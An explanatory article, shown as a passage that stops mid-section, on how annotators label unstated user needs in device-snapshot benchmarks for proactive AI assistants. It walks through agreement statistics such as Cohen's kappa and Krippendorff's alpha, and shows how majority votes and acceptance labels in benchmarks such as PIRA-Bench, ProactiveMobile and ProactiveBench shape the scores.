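# Labelling what a user needed from a simulated device snapshot, and what annotator disagreement does to the results

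## What annotators are asked to decide, and how their agreement is measured

A proactive assistant is a program that follows what happens on a person's phone or computer and offers help before the person asks for it. Such programs now usually run on a large language model. *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an email from John suggesting a meeting. A proactive assistant notices the email and offers to schedule the meeting, while an ordinary, reactive assistant waits for the user to tell it to. The idea is older than large language models. *Anticipatory Mobile Computing* (Pejovic and Musolesi, 2014) cited Google Now, a product meant to give phone users any information or function they might need without an explicit request.

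To test such an assistant, researchers show it a device snapshot, the recorded or invented state of a device at one moment. Lu and colleagues combine what the user has been doing (typing, browsing), what has happened on the device (a new email, an application closing) and the current state of files and open pages. *PIRA-Bench* (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a sequence of about thirty screenshots and a profile of the user. The assistant must work out the unstated need, which is help the user would want at that moment but has not asked for. To score the answer, someone has to decide what the need was, usually an outside annotator who reads the snapshot but is not the user it describes. Some benchmarks ask annotators to write needs down, while others ask them to accept or reject offers of help.

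### Need, content and timing

For example, a phone is on Do Not Disturb at 14:20 on a weekday, the calendar shows a medical appointment at 14:30, and a call comes in. In one version the caller is the clinic, and in another it is the user's child's school. The assistant can put the call through, show a banner, text the caller, save a reminder for later, or do nothing.

A label on this snapshot can answer any of three questions:

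- Does the user need anything?
- What does the user need?
- Should the assistant act now?

Suppose that annotators A and B both look at the version with the school and agree that the user needs to know the school rang, but disagree about when. A would put the call through at once, because a school that rings a parent in the middle of the afternoon may be calling about a sick child. B would hold the news until the appointment is over, because the user switched on Do Not Disturb and the school can try another contact. If the benchmark records only whether each would accept the offer "Put this call through?", A answers yes and B answers no, and B's answer can't be distinguished from that of an annotator who thinks the user needs nothing.

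Lu and colleagues write part of this distinction into their definitions. One variable, N, is 1 if the user needs assistance and 0 if not. Another, R, records acceptance:

R = 1 if the assistant proposes a task that the user accepts, or if it proposes nothing and N = 0. Otherwise, R = 0.

Silence therefore counts as correct only when the user has no need. B sees a need but wants the assistant to stay quiet for the next hour. The formula can't represent that combination, so B must either mark silence as a mistake or claim that the user needs nothing.

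*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates need from timing. Its premise is that detecting a relevant need does not by itself make an intervention acceptable, and annotators can approve a response that only observes when restraint is better. When annotators reject an intervention, they record separately whether it came too early or too late ("premature", "belated") and whether it did too little or too much ("insufficient", "excessive"). B would call an immediate interruption premature. An assistant that cancelled the appointment and told the school that the parent was on the way would be "excessive".

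*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives annotators four options, rather than yes or no, for whether an assistant should act now: take the proposed action, ask the user's permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. An assistant may hold back to ask permission ("Do you want to take this?") or to ask for a missing fact ("Is this the school's office or the nurse?"). If a benchmark merges these two options, its results can't show whether the assistant lacked permission or information.

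### Why there is often no fact to check against

When a user tells an assistant to move a meeting to three o'clock, anyone can check the calendar afterwards. Unstated needs can seldom be checked this way, partly because the user in the snapshot often does not exist. Lu and colleagues recorded real activity on computers, but had GPT-4o generate scenarios and events based on it. Pei and colleagues had a language model write the responsibilities, applications and events of fifty people. Because the events in such snapshots never happened, there is nobody to ask whether the assistant's interruption was welcome.

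A real user would pose a different difficulty, because they would know things that aren't in the snapshot. The appointment may be the child's, in which case the school is probably ringing to ask where the child is. The child may have had a fever at breakfast. The clinic may be calling to say the doctor is running forty minutes late, or the call may be an automatic reminder that the user has already heard twice.

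Even the Do Not Disturb setting is weak evidence of what a user needed. *Student programming behavior with and without phone notification suppression* (2026) describes it as a feature designed to suppress "non-essential" notifications, and people differ on which notifications are essential. In *Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (2016), a study in which people spent 24 hours without push notifications, 13 of the 30 participants said they would use Do Not Disturb or something similar in future. Eleven of them had particular times or activities in mind, such as studying, and the other two meant to leave it on permanently. If a user always has the setting on, an annotator can't tell from it what the user needed at the time of the snapshot, and would be guessing if they concluded that the user was with the doctor and didn't want to be interrupted.

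Chai and colleagues write that objective ground truth for latent intents is inherently hard to establish because human goals are subjective. They ask three people to annotate each case and keep the intents that at least two of them identified, which produces a majority label. Pochampally treats such labels as an informed reference point rather than ground truth. *ProACT* (2026), whose annotators decide whether an assistant in a group conversation should speak or stay silent, uses the term "reference annotations" because the right moment to speak can depend on context.

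Annotators' judgments often can't be checked against a known correct answer, a problem decades older than assistants. In a 2012 introduction to agreement statistics for medical researchers, McHugh quotes the statistician Jacob Cohen: "In the typical situation, there is no criterion for the 'correctness' of judgments". Agreement between annotators has to serve as a substitute, and how well it does so depends on why they disagree.

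### Errors, missing information and preferences

Some labels are wrong because the annotator misread the snapshot, for example by overlooking the Do Not Disturb symbol or mistaking tomorrow's appointment for today's. Annotators change these labels once someone points out the mistake.

Other labels differ because the snapshot lacks relevant information. Annotator A assumes the school is calling about an injury, and annotator B assumes the call is a recorded message about a fundraising fair. Neither has misread the snapshot, and they would probably give the same label if it included the school's voicemail.

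Annotators can also disagree when both have full information. If both know that the child has forgotten a lunch box, A may still want to be told immediately while B would not. This disagreement is not an error to correct. *ProAgent* (2025) reports a user study with twenty participants in which the value of proactive help varied with individual preferences, and participants often felt that a generic question about whether they needed help was an unnecessary interruption.

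Research on language data supports a similar division, though the categories differ somewhat. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, took 2,574 tweets on which crowd workers had disagreed about offensiveness and had a linguist assign a main cause to each. The linguist attributed 1,699 to subjectivity, 503 to ambiguity, 360 to missing information and 12 to sloppy annotation. The last figure understates carelessness among annotators in general, because the dataset came from a project with strict quality control. The causes are also hard to tell apart, and a second linguist who coded a sample of 200 tweets reached only moderate agreement with the first. Tweets need a separate category for ambiguity because sarcasm or a metaphor can stay open to two readings. In a device snapshot, much of what looks ambiguous (a calendar entry that reads "Dr K 14:30") would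 become clear with one more fact, so it belongs with missing information.

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, reserve the term "human label variation" for legitimate disagreement, as opposed to error. They cite an analysis of two datasets of human preferences between chatbot answers, in which more than 30% of the examples contained disagreement and pure annotation error explained fewer than a quarter of those. The analysis did not cover device snapshots, so the proportions may not carry over. Missing information may well cause more of the disagreement over snapshots, since much of what determines a user's need happens off the screen. Even so, treating every disagreement as a mistake looks hard to defend.

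Two tested procedures can help identify when disagreement comes from annotator error. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 items, wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, and in a second round judged whether the labels and explanations were valid. *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends giving the same item to the same annotator again. A person with a settled preference should repeat the label, while a person who slipped or found the item difficult may not. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a finding that annotators answered inconsistently around 25% of the time across four language tasks.

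Disagreement caused by missing information calls for a different method, which is to supply the missing fact and see whether the labels converge. Chai and colleagues do something close to this with user profiles, where the same housing search should lead to premium property being recommended to a wealthy user and affordable rentals to a student. A profile will not settle every disagreement, however, because some have more than one source. Sandri and colleagues found that about 40% of their tweets fitted more than one category of disagreement, often both subjectivity and missing information. A's readiness to interrupt the appointment likewise depends partly on a guess about why the school is calling and partly on how much A minds being interrupted.

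### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement:

Pₒ = number of snapshots on which both annotators give the same label / number of snapshots

Suppose annotators A and B each mark the same 100 snapshots as "help needed" or "not needed". Each marks 20 as "help needed", and they have 8 of those in common.

| | B: help needed | B: not needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
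| A: help needed | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| A: not needed | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 8 + 68 = 76 snapshots, so percent agreement is 76%. McHugh would conclude that 24% of the data are wrong, because only one of two raters can be right when they differ. That conclusion is doubtful for proactive help, because there is no single right answer when annotators differ in preference. The 24% also leaves out the snapshots on which both annotators made the same mistake.

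Percent agreement has a further weakness, which is the reason that *Beyond kappa* (1999), a review of agreement measures, calls it clearly inadequate on its own. Two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₑ is the agreement one would expect by chance if each annotator kept to their own rate of marking needs but chose the snapshots independently of the other. For A and B the chance that both mark a need is 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, and the chance that neither does is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. Pₑ is therefore 0.68, and

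κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25

The numerator is the agreement that A and B achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. Here the ratio is a quarter. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The table also supports a cautious reading of their agreement, since B confirms 8 of the 20 needs that A marks, or 40%, and random marking would have produced 4.

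### Three or more annotators

Many benchmarks use three annotators, and Cohen's formula covers two. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea by counting agreeing pairs. Let n be the number of annotators per snapshot and nᵢⱼ the number who gave snapshot i the label j. The agreement on that snapshot is

Pᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

With three annotators, Pᵢ is 1 for a unanimous snapshot and 1/3 for a two-to-one split, because one of the three pairs agrees. Pₒ is the average of Pᵢ over all snapshots. Chance agreement is Pₑ = Σⱼ pⱼ², where pⱼ is the share of all annotators' labels that went to label j. Kappa is then calculated from Pₒ and Pₑ as in Cohen's formula.

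Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

For plain categories, Dₒ is the share of pairs of labels on the same snapshot that differ, and Dₑ is the share expected to differ among pairs drawn at random from all the labels. Alpha can be computed even when some annotators skipped some snapshots. It can also give more weight to large disagreements than to small ones, which helps with graded labels such as "remind", "prepare" and "carry out". For A and B, all three statistics are 0.25 because both annotators mark needs at the same rate. The statistics differ when one annotator marks needs much more often than another.

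Agreement also depends on the choice of categories. Pochampally's three annotators reached an alpha of 0.543 on whether the assistant should act at all and 0.437 on which of the four responses it should give.

### Rare needs

Users need no help at most moments of the day, so a realistic collection of snapshots contains many more "not needed" labels than any other kind. This inflates percent agreement. If two annotators each mark 5 snapshots out of 100 and never pick the same one, they still agree on the 90 that neither marked. Percent agreement is therefore 90%, even though they have no need in common. Chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is −0.05. Agreement of 76% means more when needs are frequent. If A and B had each marked 50 snapshots and still agreed on 76, kappa would have been 0.52.

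Published studies also report low kappas alongside high agreement. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) reports that human annotators and a language model acting as judge agreed on 84.7% to 97.2% of items for two of the questions, but kappa was only 0.20 to 0.55 because the model gave most items the same label. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, a hospital study, reports one item with 97% agreement and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.027. Kappa was undefined for five other items because all raters gave the same answer every time, which makes chance agreement 100% and the formula zero divided by zero.

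Percent agreement is still informative alongside kappa, because kappa depends on how common needs are as well as on how accurate the annotators are. Suppose every snapshot has a correct label and each annotator chooses it 85% of the time, with independent errors. The two will agree on 74.5% of snapshots however many contain a need. If half the snapshots contain one, kappa is 0.49. If one in ten does, kappa falls to 0.26, even though the annotators are just as accurate. A kappa of 0.25, like that of A and B, could therefore come from fairly careful work on rare needs or from a real difference of opinion.

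McHugh says the chance correction in kappa assumes that raters guess on every item, that they guess independently of each other, and that they choose each label about as often when guessing as they do overall. McHugh considers none of these assumptions warranted and recommends reporting both percent agreement and kappa. For two annotators choosing between two labels, a table of the four counts is better still, because readers can compute either measure from it.

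### "Fair", "moderate" and other verbal scales

Papers often translate kappa into words. On the best-known scale, which Landis and Koch published in 1977, a kappa below 0 is "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and above that "almost perfect". Altman's later version uses "poor" for everything up to 0.20, and "good" and "very good" for the top two bands. McHugh, who attributes the Landis and Koch wording to Cohen, finds it too lenient and considers any kappa below 0.60 inadequate. A and B's kappa of 0.25 is therefore "fair" according to Landis and Koch and to Altman, but inadequate according to McHugh.

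The cut-off points are not based on any calculation. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study that uses the Landis and Koch scale, states that the scale's categories are arbitrary. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* notes that what counts as good agreement depends on the purpose of the assessment. The verbal labels also hide the uncertainty in kappa. For A and B, with only 100 snapshots, the usual standard error formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.01 to 0.51, which spans "poor", "slight", "fair" and "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale.

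## Needs written down by annotators from a constructed snapshot

Some benchmark builders prepare the snapshot first, show it to annotators and ask them to write down what the user needs. Others choose the need first, then invent a snapshot that should imply it. For the call from the school, builders who start with the snapshot would show annotators the Do Not Disturb symbol, the 14:30 appointment and the incoming call, and collect whatever they wrote. Builders who start with the need would decide that the parent has to know the school is closing early, then write a voicemail, a calendar and a message from another parent to match.

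Labels that annotators write after seeing a snapshot are evidence of what an outsider can infer from it. If several annotators working separately name the same need, the snapshot points to that need fairly clearly. They may still all be wrong about the user or overlook the same thing.

A need that the designer chose in advance is certain within the scenario, and a program can often check whether the assistant met it, for example by looking in the calendar for a meeting the user needed to schedule. The weak point is the link between the evidence in the snapshot and the need. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 message threads belong to people who want a restaurant table booked, and that 45 of those 50 threads mention a restaurant, as do 190 of the other 950. The link looks strong to a designer who starts from the need, because 90% of the people who want a booking mention a restaurant. But an assistant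 starts from the thread, and only 45 of the 235 threads that mention a restaurant (19%) belong to someone who wants a booking. A designer can test the link by showing the snapshot to people who don't know the chosen need and counting how many of them name it.

### Keeping needs that two of three annotators named

For PIRA-Bench, Chai and colleagues collected 100 sequences of screenshots from phones and desktop computers and paired each with three user profiles. Every sequence includes irrelevant screens, such as idle scrolling, and some contain nothing else. Three annotators then separately listed the user's "intents", meaning specific tasks the user is likely to want next, such as booking a table for two at 7 PM. The answer key includes only intents supported by at least two annotators.

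If annotators agree that the user needs help but each names a different need, no need gets two votes and the rule leaves the key empty. Any offer of help would then count as a false alarm.

Gemini 3 Flash, a language model acting as judge, compares an assistant's proposals with the key. If the key contains at least one intent, the score is F1, which combines precision (the share of proposals that are in the key) and recall (the share of the key that the assistant proposed):

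F1 = 2m / (p + k)

Here m is the number of matches, p the number of proposals and k the number of intents in the key. If the key is empty, the judge counts false alarms. With f as the average number of false alarms per empty sequence, the false-alarm score is

1 / (1 + ln(1 + f))

The false-alarm score is 1 for an assistant that never raises a false alarm, 0.59 for one that averages one false alarm per sequence, and 0.48 for one that averages two. The final score is the average F1 multiplied by the false-alarm score.

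Chai and colleagues tested four models, alone and with a memory system that keeps a running list of possible intents and deletes outdated ones. They also asked human evaluators to do the same task. The table shows the human result and some of the model results, in percent.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-alarm score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluators | 98.76 | 89.67 | 93.89 | 96.23 | 90.35 |
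| Seed-1.8 with memory | 51.82 | 72.67 | 55.71 | 50.36 | 28.05 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro with memory | 53.05 | 78.97 | 56.58 | 45.39 | 25.68 |
| GPT-5.2 with memory | 50.52 | 84.54 | 54.68 | 43.90 | 24.00 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 31.95 | 83.37 | 40.75 | 31.31 | 12.76 |

The best model, Seed-1.8, scores 28.05, compared with 90.35 for people. Most of the gap comes from models proposing too many intents. GPT-5.2 with memory finds nearly as many of the listed intents as people do, but about half of its proposals are not in the answer key. The scoring formula implies that Seed-1.8 raised about 1.7 false alarms per empty sequence and GPT-5.2 without memory about 8, while the human evaluators raised one in every 25 sequences.

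Some of the surplus proposals could be sensible needs that were voted out because only one annotator named them. A second experiment suggests that such needs explain little of the gap. When Chai and colleagues removed the irrelevant screens from the sequences that contained intents, the precision of GPT-5.2 with memory rose from 50.52% to 92.23%. Needs that were voted out would mostly have come from the relevant screens, so the model would still have been marked down for proposing them. But the builders themselves judged which screens were irrelevant, and they may have removed some where the user did have a need. For example, a user who spends ten minutes looking at tents might welcome an offer to compare prices.

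### What a human score of 90 can mean

The human evaluators were also outsiders. Their score measures how closely they matched the majority view of three readers, who may have been the evaluators themselves. No user confirmed any of the intents, so the result is closer to an agreement statistic than to a test score and can't show that the evaluators found 90% of what a user needed.

Chai and colleagues report neither how many intents the vote removed nor whether the evaluators had also been annotators. Overlap between the two groups would raise the human score, because evaluators who had been annotators would appear more precise without understanding the user any better. If half of all people would name an intent, an annotator who names it needs only one of two colleagues to agree, which happens 75% of the time. A newcomer who names it needs two of the three annotators to have named it, which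 happens 50% of the time.

The overlap matters less when scores are this high. If every intent is equally obvious and people decide independently, a recall of 89.67% implies that about 90% of people would name a typical intent in the key. That assumes the evaluators were newcomers; if they were annotators, the figure is about 87%. Either way, the intents are fairly obvious to an outside reader. That may be partly because the builders curated the sequences and decided in advance which would contain only noise. People would probably agree less about an ordinary afternoon of phone use. Knowing how many intents received only one vote would help show how clear the snapshots were.

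The gap between 28 and 90 is therefore good evidence that, in situations most people interpreted the same way, the models offered help where people saw no reason to. It is much weaker evidence of how often a user would have welcomed the help.

### Three lists for one dinner

The vote matters more when annotators differ. Suppose the screenshots show a group of friends agreeing to have dinner on Saturday, and a model proposes {book table, set reminder}. The table gives the model's F1 against each annotator's list and against the list that remains after the vote.

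| | Needs listed | F1 of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | book table, add calendar event | 0.5 |
| Annotator B | book table, set reminder | 1.0 |
| Annotator C | book table, add calendar event, split bill | 0.4 |
| Two-of-three consensus | book table, add calendar event | 0.5 |

"Book table" has three votes and "add calendar event" has two, so both stay in the key. "Set reminder" and "split bill" have one vote each and drop out. One of the model's two proposals matches one of the two needs in the key, so the model scores 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. Its reminder counts as a mistake, and the missing calendar event counts as an omission. But the model proposed exactly what B thought the user needed, so if the user is like B, both proposals were right and nothing was missing.

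The consensus picks the better of two likely answers here. A model that proposed {book table, add calendar event} would score 1.0, 0.5 and 0.8 against the three annotators, an average of 0.77, while the model with the reminder averages 0.63. But when scored against the consensus key, the two models differ by 0.5 instead of 0.13. A later section covers how much majority labels distort scores in general.

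The result also depends on whether a reminder and a calendar event count as different needs. A calendar event usually comes with an alert, so a builder could reasonably treat the two as one. The merged need would have three votes, and the model would score 1.0. Chai and colleagues do not describe how they matched differently worded intents when they counted votes. Gemini 3 Flash also has to match intents when it compares the model's proposals with the key, and it may group them differently.

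C may have written "split bill" by mistake, since nobody can split a bill before the meal, or may know groups of friends who always agree in advance how to split it. After the vote, nobody can tell from the key which explanation is right, or even that C suggested this need.

### From a five-point score to help or silence

Annotators can also grade how much a situation calls for help. *ContextAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextAgentBench, a benchmark for assistants that run on smart glasses and earphones. Each snapshot describes in words what the wearer sees and hears and which notifications are on the phone. Many also include a persona, a short note on the wearer's identity or preferences.

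The annotators wrote the first 200 snapshots themselves, from situations they encountered in daily life, so they were closer to the user than PIRA-Bench's annotators were. Someone who describes the bus she missed that morning may well remember what she wanted at the time. But the same person wrote the scene and its label, so the label doesn't show that anyone else would have drawn the same conclusion. The annotators reviewed each other's work for format and plausibility, partly to remove excessive offers of help. Yang and colleagues describe this review but don't report how often reviewers would have chosen a different score.

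The score runs from 1 (no proactive help required) to 5 (a high level of proactive help). An assistant steps in at 3 or above. For snapshots scored 1 or 2, the key contains no action or response, so the correct behaviour is to stay silent. For the others, annotators also list the tools the assistant should use, such as a bus timetable or a weather service.

Suppose that the user reaches the stop just as the bus pulls away. One annotator gives the snapshot a 2, because the next departure is on the sign in front of the user. Another gives it a 3, because the user might be late for work. They are one point apart and may hardly disagree about the situation, but an assistant that looks up the next bus raises a false alarm according to the first and does the right thing according to the second. Other disagreements leave the label untouched:

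| Scores from two annotators | Difference | Resulting labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 point | both silence |
| 2 and 3 | 1 point | silence and help |
| 3 and 5 | 2 points | both help |

An average agreement figure for the whole scale would therefore be of limited use. It would be more informative to report how often a second annotator rates a snapshot on the other side of the line between 2 and 3 from the first.

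Yang and colleagues report four measures of an assistant's predictions. Accuracy, missed detections and false detections concern only the choice between help and silence. The fourth, root mean square error, is a typical distance between the predicted score and the annotator's score, with large misses weighted more heavily. Their own system, using Qwen2.5-7B, chose correctly in 89.4% of cases, with an error of 1.26 points. That error is larger than the one point between a 2 (silence) and a 3 (help), but an assistant that predicts 5 where the annotator wrote 3 still offers help when it should. Accuracy counts a miss only when it changes the choice between help and silence, and counts all such misses equally.

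Yang and colleagues then used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to expand the 200 examples to a benchmark of 1,000. In one of their two methods, the prompt specified a score and the model wrote a scene to fit it. The prompt told the models to consider whether users would "genuinely appreciate" the help, so the models were judging this on behalf of invented users. Annotators then judged whether each scene and its label were reasonable, which is an easier test for a label to pass than matching a score the annotators chose themselves. An annotator who accepted a score of 3 might have accepted a 2 for the same scene.

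When Yang and colleagues removed the personas from both training and testing, the accuracy of their system on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 87.4% to 80.6%. On a smaller set of 300 snapshots with real video and sound, it fell from 83.0% to 72.0%. The scene alone often does not determine whether help is welcome, which supports the view that missing information causes a good deal of disagreement over snapshots.

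### Several valid answers

Kong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ProactiveMobile*, object to the assumption that each situation has one correct action, because users differ in what they prefer. Their benchmark gives between one and three valid answers per snapshot. A snapshot combines four kinds of context:

- the user's profile and habits
- the state of the device, such as battery level, location and notifications
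- outside circumstances, such as the weather or a public holiday
- the user's recent actions, as text or as screenshots

An answer is a sequence of commands from a fixed list of 63 functions, so that a phone could carry it out.

Language models proposed these answers, and people checked them. Models first invented a profile, a device state and outside circumstances to fit records of phone use and the commands that went with them. Six models then suggested what the user might want next, producing 30 candidates per snapshot. Another model grouped similar candidates and kept the three groups with the most support. This resembles the vote in PIRA-Bench, except that models vote, and it also drops unusual needs. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the six, then translated the remaining needs into functions.

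After automatic checks, 30 trained annotators reviewed the results over four months, at a cost of $210,000. Three annotators labelled each item independently, and Kong and colleagues accepted an item only if at least two agreed on its label. Items on which all three differed could not enter the benchmark in that form, so the benchmark probably contains fewer contested items than ordinary phone use would. The paper reports 98% agreement between human experts and the model that judges answers, and over 95% agreement between five researchers and an automatic rating of each item's difficulty. Neither figure measures agreement about what users needed.

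The test set has 3,660 snapshots and 6,387 listed intents, or about 1.7 per snapshot. The assistant succeeds on a snapshot if Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as judge, finds that the assistant's answer does the same thing as any of the listed intents. When the assistant fails, Kong and colleagues also use an F1 score to find the closest listed intent, but only for analysis.

If all three dinner lists were valid answers, {book table, set reminder} would succeed because it matches B's list, and a model would no longer lose points for agreeing with one reasonable annotator. Partial answers would score lower. A model that offered only to book the table would fail, although all three annotators named that need, whereas in PIRA-Bench the same offer would score 0.67 against the consensus.

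The main results are below, in percent. A false trigger is an action on a snapshot where the correct answer is to do nothing.

| | Success rate | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on the benchmark's training set | 19.15 | 14.77 |
| o1 | 15.71 | 11.87 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 8.91 | 73.61 |
| GPT-5 | 7.39 | 34.20 |
| GPT-4o | 6.80 | 61.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without that training | 1.37 | 64.22 |

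The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores do not show what current models can do. Kong and colleagues conclude that proactive help is a specialised skill that models can learn from suitable data. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 1.37% to 19.15% after training, which supports this conclusion. But the 8,876 training snapshots come from the same dataset as the test, so the model may also have learned which kinds of need tend to appear in the dataset's answer lists. A test on two types of situation absent from the training data does not resolve this, because o1 led the trained model by only two of the 64 snapshots (18.75% to 15.63%).

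Accepting multiple answers leaves two problems. The first is that a good answer may be missing from the list. In the dinner example, a model might offer to message the friends to confirm the time, and it would fail just as if it had offered to order a taxi to the airport. The annotators checked the entries for factual accuracy, sound logic and feasibility, which can remove bad answers but can't add good ones that all six models missed. A low success rate can therefore reflect poor proposals, incomplete lists, or both.

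The lists of valid answers can represent disagreement over what to offer, but not over whether to offer anything. Doing nothing is correct only if the list is empty, so the key can't record that booking a table and doing nothing are both acceptable. If two annotators would put the school's call through and the third would wait, waiting is marked wrong. An assistant must also return an empty sequence if it sees a need that none of the 63 functions can meet, so an empty answer can mean either that the user needs nothing or that the phone can't help.

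### Choosing the need first

When benchmark builders choose a need in advance, they have to show that the snapshot implies it. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PARE-Bench, a set of 143 scenarios on a simulated phone. A language model wrote each scenario, including the story, the contents of the apps, the events and the conditions for success. A second model plays the user, opening apps and accepting or rejecting offers. This simulated user receives the goal, for instance to put a meeting with Alice in the calendar. The assistant receives only general instructions and has to infer the goal from notifications and the user's actions.

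Nathani and colleagues ran each scenario with scripted actions to confirm that it worked, then read it to check that the story was coherent, the success conditions correct and the events realistic. These checks establish that the goal is achievable and the story believable, but not that a reader who hadn't seen the goal would infer it. The researchers can't test that by reading the scenarios themselves, because a clue tends to look obvious to someone who already knows the goal. The best two assistants, using Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, succeeded in about 42% of runs. Some of the failures may come from scenarios in which the evidence fits several goals equally well.

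Simulated users with the same goal can also differ in what they accept. Nathani and colleagues changed the model that played the user on 50 of the scenarios and kept the goals the same. The user accepted 79.8% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's offers when played by GPT-5-mini, 49.5% when played by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and 80.0% when played by the much smaller Qwen 3 4B. They write that the assistants rank in the same order whichever model plays the user. That is roughly true of acceptance, where Claude always comes first, but not of success. With GPT-5-mini as the user, Claude succeeded in 45.5% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 35.0%. With Qwen as the user, Gemini succeeded in 44.5% and Claude in 36.5%.

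*π-Bench* (2026) sets needs within longer pieces of work. It has 100 tasks for five invented users, among them a pharmacist and a law trainee. Each task begins with a vague request and has several "hidden intents", such as a file-naming rule the user settled on in an earlier session. Specialists in each field supplied real working routines, and human experts reviewed every task for realism and feasibility, carried the tasks out and produced reference solutions.

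The builders also required each hidden intent to be "recoverable", which bears directly on whether the evidence implies the need. But they count an intent as recoverable if the assistant can infer it from earlier sessions or files, or if it can find out by asking a well-aimed question. A preference that appears nowhere in the evidence can therefore qualify, provided that the simulated user would state it when asked. The score for proactivity treats the two routes alike:

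proactivity = (intents met without being told + intents learned by asking) / all hidden intents

Suppose a task has ten hidden intents. An assistant that works out seven from the files and an assistant that asks seven good questions both score 70%. Asking is often right, but it means the score can't show how many of the needs followed from the evidence. The best average, 67.0% for GPT-5.4, has the same ambiguity. *π-Bench* records the two routes separately before adding them up, so it could report both counts. The count of intents worked out from the files would be the better guide to what the evidence implied.

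## Accept-or-reject judgements on proposed help

When the answer key is written in advance, a good offer that nobody thought of gets no credit. Benchmark builders can avoid this by showing annotators what an assistant proposed and asking whether the user would accept it. In the dinner example, an annotator who would never have written down "message the friends to confirm the time" may well accept that offer when shown it. Recognising acceptable help is easier than inventing it, and nobody has to decide whether a reminder and a calendar event are the same need.

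The annotator judges only whether the user would accept the offers shown, and this doesn't establish what the user most wanted. A parent who would have liked to take the school's call might accept a reminder to ring back, since that is better than nothing.

If a benchmark treats silence as correct whenever the annotator rejects every offer, the choice of offers can decide whether silence counts as correct. Annotator B wanted the news from the school held until the appointment was over, so B would probably reject an offer to deliver it immediately but accept an offer to deliver it afterwards.

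| Offers shown to B | B accepts | Correct behaviour according to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Put the call through; show a banner now | neither | silence |
| Put the call through; remind the user at 15:00 to ring the school | the reminder | help |

B's opinion of the snapshot is the same in both rows, but a silent assistant counts as right under the first label and wrong under the second.

### How ProactiveBench collected its labels

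The method dates from October 2024, when Lu and colleagues released a benchmark called ProactiveBench. They logged keystrokes, mouse clicks and web pages on real computers, and had a language model turn the logs into short descriptions of events, such as a user switching to a code editor and doing nothing there. They then labelled offers of help in four steps:

1. Nine language models each propose a task, based on the events so far.
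2. A program keeps the five proposals with the smallest total cosine distance, which are roughly the five most alike.
3. Three annotators each accept or reject the proposals, or choose "reject all".
4. A majority vote settles each proposal.

The annotators then see the next event and repeat the process until the sequence ends. This produced 1,760 entries, each with a series of events, a proposal and three annotators' decisions. Lu and colleagues used most of them to train a reward model, which then scored assistants in place of the annotators.

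The definition counts silence as correct only when the user needs no help (N = 0), so every event must have a value of N, which is taken from the judgements on proposals. N is 1 if a proposal is accepted and 0 if the annotator chooses "reject all", which is supposed to mean that the events don't imply any task the user might assign. An annotator can therefore determine whether silence was correct without considering it as an option.

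One exception is the "special events" mentioned in the annotation guidelines that Lu and colleagues published with the 2025 conference version of the paper. For these events, annotators choose between two answers to whether help is needed. The paper doesn't give their number. One published entry has an empty proposal, and all three annotators rejected it, which means they thought the user needed help. The user had been researching sustainable brands, looking at a clothing company's website and typing notes about its prices. The entry doesn't record what help the annotators had in mind, so the label would be unanimous even if one had wanted a table of prices and another a list of similar companies.

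### What "reject all" covers

The guidelines give "reject all" a broader meaning than the definition does. They tell annotators to choose it if none of the tasks are appropriate, or if they do not want to be disturbed. An annotator who follows them will choose "reject all" in any of three situations:

- The user needs nothing.
- The user needs help, but none of the five proposals would provide it.
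- The user needs help, but not now.

Only the first case matches N = 0. In the third, silence is still right, but not for the reason the label implies. The mislabelling is more troublesome when none of the five proposals would provide the help the user needs, because a silent assistant then gets credit for missing a real need.

Ordinary rejections also don't show why a proposal was rejected. In an appendix, Lu and colleagues sort bad proposals into four kinds: those that aren't tasks, are too vague, are irrelevant, or come when the user does not want an interruption. In one example, a user searches for a way to make part of a web page fade in and out, and GPT-4o-mini offers to compile resources, tutorials and documentation. They consider this offer unclear and far too much. About two and a half minutes later, apparently in the same session, the user opens a page in the browser, and GPT-4o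 offers to troubleshoot the fading effect if it doesn't work. They think the assistant should have stayed silent, because it wasn't yet clear whether the edit had succeeded. An acceptance label records both offers as rejected, although the second might have been welcome a minute later, with the effect visibly broken, while the first would have been poor at any time.

This affects how to read the benchmark's false alarm rate. Lu and colleagues describe it as the share of proposals made when the user needed none, but they count as a false positive any proposal that the user rejects. The reported rate is therefore simply the share of proposals rejected:

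false alarm rate = rejected proposals / all proposals = 1 − precision

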